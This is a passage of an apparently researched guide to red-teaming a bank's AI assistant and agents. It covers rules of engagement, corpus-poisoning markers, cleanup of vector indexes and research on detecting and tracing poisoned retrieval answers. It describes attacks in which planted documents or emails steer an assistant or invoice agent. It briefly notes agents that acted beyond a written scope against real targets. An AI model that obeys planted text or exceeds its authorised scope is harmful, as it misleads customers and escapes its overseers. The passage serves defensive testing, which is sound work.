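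Publishing the three patches afterwards would have identified the people who had replied to them, so the researchers first sought those people's consent. The bank should therefore decide before the test whether its report may include messages from outsiders.

Later, the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) confirmed the board's findings but added a missing email address, which a visiting student had used to send four patches. The university did not describe those patches as part of the experiment. Still, the omission is a good reason for a red team to list every account and address before testing starts.

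If the bank's assistant retrieves pages from a public software project, the testers should not plant a marker in that project. The bank can instead save a private copy of one page, add the marker and serve that copy only to the test accounts.

### Whether AI tests need conventional rules

Sinha and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that AI red teaming should become a specialised part of cybersecurity red teaming, and formal rules of engagement are one of their main reasons. They propose that the host organisation define the scope, the attackers to imitate and the evidence it wants, and give good-faith testers reasonable legal protection. The testers would contribute their experience to the rules and then follow them.

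The two sides also agree on who will report a weakness to affected outsiders. Sinha and colleagues describe how researchers found a way to extract training data from OpenAI's models. OpenAI fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness. The EU forbids testers from disclosing results without authorisation, so the bank's rules should specify who will tell the model supplier about a weakness and when.

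Their evidence that AI red teams lack such rules comes from the review in which no AI paper reported a pre-engagement stage. Those papers did not report conventional scanning or vulnerability analysis either. The review is only indirect evidence about practice, because researchers may agree on rules without reporting them.

Sinha and colleagues also discuss the opposing view that AI is fundamentally different from software. Its supporters want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate reward programmes with their own rules. They fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route, whether through the model or the software around it. They add that individually safe components can form an unsafe system, and that engineers can use the right controls to build a secure system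 from insecure components.

The combined approach is more convincing for a live test at a bank. Rules that covered only the model would miss the file permissions, ingestion job and index that the marker document passes through before it reaches the model. But the other side has a point about structure, because a bank that reused its standard rules unchanged would ban damage without defining a wrong answer.

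### How instructions change what attackers find

The rules and briefing may also influence the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 AI red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. The instructions differed in 13 ways, including their length, their examples and how they defined harm. Some told the attacker to ignore ethical constraints, while others set boundaries and forbade certain actions. Instructions for human testers often included such prohibitions, which suggests that AI exercises are more formal than their lack of a pre-engagement stage implies.

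The researchers then ran an experiment with a language model as the attacker. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises and adapted each to three kinds of harm, described at three levels of detail. This produced 45 versions. They generated 100 attacks from each version and ran them against five models:

5 × 3 × 3 × 100 × 5 = 22,500 attacks

Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions described the harm very broadly or very specifically than when the description fell in between. They also succeeded more often with short or long instructions than with medium-length ones. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they explicitly defined the harm. Feffer and colleagues found the same patterns when they used a frontier model as both attacker and target.

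The result on detail is the best supported, because the researchers deliberately varied the level of detail within each set of instructions. Length, examples and definitions varied mostly between the five original sets. With only five sets, it is hard to know whether the definitions lowered the success rate or whether the sets that had them differed in some other way.

A bank should not remove its definition of harm to help the testers succeed, because the definition protects customers. It could instead give the testers a specific goal, such as making the test copy state a two-day recall deadline, and put the limits in a separate part of the plan. The experiment did not test this arrangement or vary the forbidden actions separately. Human testers on a live system may also react differently from a model that writes attack prompts.

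Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the testers' instructions with the results. A bank cannot do that for a confidential test, but it can include the exact instructions in the test report. A later reader could then tell whether the testers looked for a way to poison the agent's memory and found none, or were never told to look.

### Testers who use AI themselves

Testers may also use AI as a tool. The cybersecurity industry body CREST has surveyed 26 firms that provide threat-led tests about this use. The survey does not cover AI systems as targets, so it does not show how well these firms can test a retrieval corpus or a fraud model.

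According to Help Net Security's *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*, 21 of the 26 firms (81%) had moved beyond experimenting with AI. They used it most often for reports and assessments, then for research on the target. None of the 11 providers of regulated tests that answered a question about autonomy let AI carry out testing activities autonomously, but one commercial provider did.

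About 92% of respondents thought that sending a client's information to an outside AI service required the client's explicit approval, and 62% thought the same of autonomous testing actions. The question asked which uses most clearly required approval, so the other 38% may still have thought that autonomous testing required it. The sample was so small that each firm accounts for almost four percentage points.

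The bank can turn these concerns into two more clauses:

1. The testers may not send the bank's data to an outside AI service without the control team's written approval. The approval specifies where the service stores the data, how long it keeps them and whether it trains models on them.
2. No AI tool may act on a live system until a named tester has approved that action. Software blocks every address outside the scope and enforces the query limits.

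The second clause relies on software because an AI tool could use up the hourly limit of 40 questions in seconds, and because the UK AI Security Institute's experiments suggest that a written scope may not restrain an agent. The ECB also wants contracts to forbid testers from threatening or bribing employees, and the bank should apply that ban to messages a tester's AI tool writes.

Human approval gives the blue team more time to react than it would have in a real attack. A criminal's AI tool might move through a network in minutes, while a tester's tool waits for someone to approve each step. CREST recommends recording such changes to the test conditions and considering how they affect the conclusions. The log should therefore include the time of each request and approval, so that the bank can subtract the waiting time when it assesses the blue team's response.

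In July 2026 CREST introduced a separate accreditation for firms that use AI in penetration testing, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists the first ten firms to receive it. CREST's website lists security testing of AI as a separate form of assurance that is still to come, so the current accreditation isn't proof that a firm knows how to attack AI systems, though a bank could easily mistake it for that.

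Until that exists, the bank has to check the testers' experience itself. The ECB already expects the red team to explain how its skills match the scope, and gives Linux and mainframe systems as examples. The invented bank's control team could ask which tester has worked with a retrieval index and have that person explain how they would confirm that a deleted marker was no longer in it.

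## Stopping the test, cleaning up and reporting its limits

When testers reach a stop condition, they phone the control team and stop working. The marker document they planted stays in the payments folder, where the assistant can still retrieve it. The invented bank therefore has to prepare, before the test begins, a way to remove planted items that doesn't depend on the testers.

### Preparation

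A snapshot of the corpus is useful only if the bank can restore from it. A few weeks before the test, staff can rehearse by deleting a real but outdated document, measuring how long the assistant keeps retrieving it, and then restoring it from the snapshot.

Testers should compare the number of entries in the index before the test and after the restoration. If the index held 2,000,000 entries and now holds 1,999,990, the restoration probably missed a document with ten chunks. Even if the counts match, the document may have come back without the labels that limit who can read it, so an employee outside the permitted group should also ask the assistant about it.

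The control team also keeps a list of everything the testers plant. For a marker document, the list gives the file's path, document identifier, hash, code word and expiry time, and the account that saved it. The chunk identifiers don't exist until the ingestion job has run, so the testers add them the next morning. The list also includes the payment numbers of test payments and the database identifiers of memory entries.

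The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) requires a similar list in the testers' report, covering any artefacts that could plausibly remain on the firm's systems. Testers typically describe these by details such as filename, path and hash, which are enough to find an implant on a server but not a chunk or a summary. Testers also have up to four weeks after active testing to submit the report, which would be too late for a marker that expires after 48 hours.

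### Counting retrievals

While the marker is live, software should count every retrieval of it by an account that doesn't belong to the testers. Under the bank's rules, one such retrieval stops the test. The count has to come from the retrieval logs, because a chunk can reach the model without appearing in its answer.

A count of zero can mean that nobody else retrieved the marker or that the counter is broken. The testers can check the counter by retrieving the marker themselves and confirming that the log records it. If a customer website sends every question through one account, the log can't show which customer received the chunk. If the testers also use that account, they could mistake a real customer's question for one of their own.

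The software should send an alert at once instead of adding the count to a daily report. At the UK AI Security Institute, agents acted against real targets for three days before anyone noticed.

### What an off switch has to act on

Disconnecting every tester leaves an implant idle because it no longer receives commands, but it doesn't stop a planted document. The ingestion job still indexes the document on schedule, and the assistant still retrieves it when employees ask questions.

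The date limit that testers build into an implant doesn't work for a document either. A program can check the date before it runs, but for a document, the software that reads it has to check. The bank can label the marker's chunks with the test's code name and an expiry time. The retrieval software then excludes them after that time, or as soon as a control team member turns on a block. It must exclude them before it selects the closest chunks.

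The switch also has to cover every place the text may have reached. It should discard cached answers based on the labelled chunks, prevent the agent from recalling memories that came from them, and pause ingestion and retraining so that neither makes new copies. Pausing ingestion also delays genuine updates. Employees edit 200 documents a day, so the bank could accept a pause of a few hours more easily than one of a week.

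A fast switch removes only part of the delay. In the earlier example of a false notice, the bank expected 0.25 harmful decisions an hour and took two hours to respond. Replacing the hour it spent clearing the index and cache with a five-minute block would lower the expected total from 0.5 to

0.25 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 5/60) ≈ 0.27

Most of the remaining delay is the time people take to notice and decide. The control team and the test manager should therefore agree in advance that whoever is on duty can block a planted item before consulting the others.

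### Removing the item in the right order

Once the block is on, the bank can remove the item. If staff delete the index entries before the source file, the next ingestion run may create them again. If the block isn't working and staff clear the assistant's cache too early, the assistant may refill it from the same chunks.

| Step | How it can fail | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Block retrieval | A chunk lost its label when the ingestion job split the document | A test account can still retrieve the code word |
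| 2. Delete the source file | A synchronised laptop puts the file back | A file with the listed hash reappears |
| 3. Delete the index entries | One replica was offline | The same question retrieves different chunks on repeated attempts |
| 4. Clear the caches | The cache doesn't record which documents an answer came from | The code word appears in an answer for which the log has no search |
| 5. Delete memory entries | The agent saved the text in different words | The agent mentions form QX-7714 in a new session |
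| 6. Clear the training queues | The pipeline had already copied the data | The next training set contains a listed record |
| 7. Flag the affected backups | Another department keeps backups of its own | A later restoration brings the item back |
| 8. Correct answers already given | An employee passed the answer on by phone | A customer quotes it after the correction |

Some of these failures may not appear for months. If the bank keeps backups for a year, someone has to keep the list of planted items for at least as long and check every restored system against it before the assistant reconnects. A planted document restored from a backup would be as easy to retrieve as before, unlike an implant with a date limit.

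The blue team can also make copies that the testers don't know about. A defender who finds the marker might attach it to an incident ticket or upload it to an outside analysis service. The European Commission requires the testers to include in their report every action they know the blue team took to reconstruct the attack or limit its effects. The control team needs that information earlier, while it can still find the copies.

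If a wrong answer reaches someone outside the test despite the restrictions on the marker, the retrieval log shows whom to contact. The correction should give the right rule without repeating the wrong one, for example: "The answer you received on 5 March about recalling transfers was wrong. Customers have ten days." The ECB also lists "potential breach notification" among the restoration procedures, so the bank's lawyers should check whether the bank has to notify anyone else.

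### How vector databases delete and restore records

The index needs a separate check, because an entry deleted from a vector database, which stores embeddings, may not be erased immediately. Many of these databases arrange entries in a graph that links each one to similar entries, and searches follow those links. Removing an entry outright could break the route to its neighbours, so the database often marks it as deleted, leaves it out of search results and erases it during later maintenance.

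The deletion mark is enough to protect users, but the text and its embedding may stay on the disk for some time, and any snapshot taken in that period may contain them. The bank should find out when maintenance runs and flag all snapshots up to that date, not only those from the 48 hours when the marker was live.

A large index usually runs on several machines, and one may confirm a deletion before the others have applied it. Staff should therefore look up each of the marker's entries by identifier on every copy of the index to check that none remain. Deleting by label is more convenient but misses any chunk that has lost its label. Some databases also report success when no entry matched the request, so a mistyped identifier can look like a completed deletion. Looking up each entry before and after deleting it would expose the mistake.

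Restoration often replaces a whole collection, which would overwrite later changes and bring back anything staff had since deleted. It is safer to restore the snapshot to a separate collection, with no connection to the assistant, and copy only the missing entries to the live index. If an emergency forces the bank to restore everything, it should repeat the listed deletions before reconnecting the assistant. Products differ on all these points, so staff should read the supplier's documentation and confirm it in the rehearsal.

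### Restoring before the replay

This procedure conflicts with TIBER-EU's preference for restoring systems after the replay, because the replay may take place ten weeks after active testing ends. But the ECB writes only that restoration should "ideally" wait. It also lets the control team start fixing a critical vulnerability during active testing, in close consultation with the test manager, if the fix disturbs the test and its secrecy as little as possible. Removing a text that could mislead customers is at least as urgent. The European Commission's regulation, which takes precedence, requires restoration "at the end of testing" and does not mention waiting for the replay.

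The control team can decide case by case when to remove an item, based on what it could do in the meantime. An idle implant can stay in place for the blue team to examine. Anything the live system could retrieve, recall or train on should be removed as soon as the testers have their evidence, even during the active phase.

Before deleting the marker, the testers export the file, its chunks, their embeddings and labels, and the relevant logs, so that the defenders still have something to study. They hash the export so that anyone can later check that it hasn't changed, and store it where no ingestion job can reach it. For the replay, they load the marker into the test copy, and the defenders follow it from the folder to the answer. Defenders who want to practise on the live system can look for a second harmless marker, which the testers plant openly during the joint exercise.

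The logs may expire before the replay. If the testers plant the marker in week 2 of a 12-week test and replay the attack ten weeks after the test ends, the replay will come about 20 weeks (140 days) after the planting. A bank that deletes its retrieval logs after 90 days will have lost the record by then unless the testers exported it.

Evidence from the test can poison the bank's live corpus. For example, the testers' report may quote the false notice they used on the test copy, and someone may save that report in a folder that the assistant indexes. The ECB already requires restricted access to the report and a register of every copy, and the same rules should cover the exported evidence.

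### Checking by sample

After the clean-up, the testers could ask the assistant 300 questions and look for planted content in the answers. Suppose they find none. If a share *p* of all answers still contained it, the chance that 300 independent questions would miss it is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper bound at the usual 95% level:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The assistant answers 20,000 questions a day, so a perfect result is still compatible with about 200 affected answers a day.

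The false notice about recalls could easily have passed this check. The assistant retrieved it for 0.5% of questions. Even if nobody had deleted it, the chance that 300 random questions would all fail to retrieve it is

0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 22%

To lower the bound to one answer a day by asking more questions, the testers would need about 60,000 clean results, equal to three days of the bank's entire traffic. Focusing on the relevant subject takes fewer questions. If 200 of the daily questions concern recalls and the testers draw all 300 of their questions from that group, the 1% bound applies to those 200, or two answers a day. That bound doesn't cover answers about refunds or complaints, where the false claim may also have spread.

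To find copies of the marker document, the bank should search every store for the listed identifiers, hashes and code word. A complete search has no sampling error, but it will miss a copy that someone has reworded. The bank should therefore also ask questions about form QX-7714, which can reveal a reworded copy even when nobody knows where it is. Random questions won't work, because no genuine user asks about that form.

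### Methods for detecting poisoned answers

A reworded copy could escape both checks. Researchers have also developed ways to recognise poisoned answers, and some of these methods look inside the language model. In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on a model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing a prompt. The detector caught about 98% of poisoned answers and usually wrongly flagged about 1% of correct ones, though it flagged 7.5% in one configuration.

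Those rates would still produce mostly false alarms at the bank. The detector would catch about 59 of the 60 wrong answers the false notice caused each day, but it would also flag 1% of the other 19,940 answers, or about 199. Only 23% of the flagged answers would be poisoned. After a successful clean-up, the bank would still get about 200 false alarms a day.

The method also requires access to the model's activations, which a bank usually doesn't have if it rents the model through an online service. Tan and colleagues tested it on models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights, all now old. The method flags an answer but doesn't identify the document responsible.

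In *When Context Bites*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined the model's attention, roughly the weight it gives each part of the prompt. Attention was spread across the retrieved documents in normal answers but concentrated on the planted ones in poisoned answers. They also found that models often produced poisoned answers with more confidence than normal ones, so a bank can't count on hesitant wording to reveal a problem.

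Screening the documents doesn't require looking inside the model, but attackers can adapt to it. *CleanBase* (2026) describes a method that looks for groups of similar planted documents. It can't detect planted documents if an attacker uses only one or two for a question, so it would miss the bank's single false notice. In *TriShieldRAG* (2026), the first of three layers of defence missed all 500 poisoned documents after the attacker adapted them.

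*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) examined filters based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. One filter missed only 6.2% of the poisoned texts the researchers generated from a known attack's template, but it could not reliably detect the text from the original attack. The paper also notes that attackers often present a false claim as a correction. A genuine notice that the bank had changed its recall deadline would look much the same.

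### Tracing an answer to its source

Tracing starts from a wrong answer, so it doesn't require screening the whole corpus. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which describes itself as the first work on the problem, relies on users to report wrong answers through a feedback button. At the bank, an employee who believed the two-day deadline would have no reason to press the button.

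RAGForensics uses a language model to identify poisoned texts. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports that RAGForensics missed 54% to 87% of the planted texts in four attacks that made the system refuse to answer. Instructions in those texts misled the model judging them.

The researchers' own method, RAGOrigin, ranks texts by similarity to the question and gives them to a language model in small groups until the model no longer produces the wrong answer for enough of the groups. It then scores each text on how well it matches the question and how strongly it pushes the model towards the wrong answer, and sorts the scores into two clusters. RAGOrigin missed fewer than 1% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the genuine texts it examined. The attacks succeeded at least 69% of the time before the researchers removed the flagged texts, and at most 1%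 of the time afterwards.

The main experiments used five planted texts per question, so the results may be less reliable for a single notice. The sorting step always produces a suspicious cluster, so it could flag genuine documents if the wrong answer had another cause, such as the model's own error. The bank would have to rule out other causes before deleting anything.

Removing a sentence planted in a genuine document takes more precision, because deleting the whole chunk would also remove correct text. In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) traced wrong answers to the exact characters responsible. Their method hides one piece of the retrieved text at a time and asks the question again to see whether the wrong answer disappears. On one dataset, it scored between 0.86 and 0.98 against five attacks, where 1 means it marked exactly the planted characters. It did worse on a second dataset.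 Cui and Liu warn that a leftover fragment may still work after someone splits the document differently or rebuilds the index.

In their experiments, one model, GPT-5-mini, declined to answer 88% to 97% of the questions with poisoned texts and gave a traceable false answer to at most about 10%. If the bank's assistant behaved similarly, a search for the false deadline would find few wrong answers even though many employees were getting no answer. The testers should therefore also compare the refusal rate for questions about recalls before and after the clean-up.

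For a red-team test, the list of planted items is still a better guide than any of these methods, because the testers know what they planted. Tracing becomes useful if a wrong answer persists after every listed item has been removed. Cui and Liu's method requires the bank to have already logged the document identifiers, the chunk boundaries and the exact text it gave the model.

### What the final report must disclose

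The European Commission requires the testers' report to list the flags they did and did not reach, the successful and unsuccessful attack paths, any deviations from the plan and any leg-ups. The firm's summary must add the risk-management measures and the reasons for including or excluding functions and their supporting systems.

An attack that the control team ruled out early can still go unrecorded. If it was never in the plan, leaving it out isn't a deviation, and if it had no flag, there is no uncaptured flag to report. The attestation must cover in-scope functions that weren't tested, but it has no entry for individual components. A bank could therefore truthfully record that it had tested payments even if nobody had attacked the fraud model.

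The bank can close this gap by adding a table to both reports:

| Attack | What the testers did | What they found | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| False notice in the corpus | Marker on the live system, false notice on the copy | The route works, and the copied model repeated the false deadline in 60% of 1,000 answers that used the notice | Whether employees would have acted on it |
| Evasion of the fraud model | 50 live payments between test accounts | The bank released all 50 | Whether another bank would have stopped the money |
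| Poisoned training data | Copy only | The retrained copy released payments that the original had held | Whether a check in the live pipeline would have caught the data |
| Malicious email to the invoice agent | Live run with outside recipients blocked | The agent tried to forward an invoice | What it would have done after a reply |
| False page on the public web | Left out | Nothing | Whether the assistant would have repeated the claim |

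For each limited or omitted attack, the report should name the condition that was not met and the safeguards the control team considered. Otherwise, readers could easily think that the testers looked for a weakness and found none.

The ECB also requires each finding to include what the real impact would have been without the test's limitations. For an AI component, that is usually an estimate. The bank could report that a real attacker might have caused 60 wrong answers a day, but it should state the retrieval and repetition rates behind that estimate and whether each figure came from the live system, the copy or neither.

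The report should also give the results of the clean-up, including any item that staff could not confirm they had removed, the date when the last affected backup expires, and the number and subject of the questions in the final check. A supervisor who reads that 300 questions produced no planted content can then work out that the bank has ruled out only rates above about 1%.
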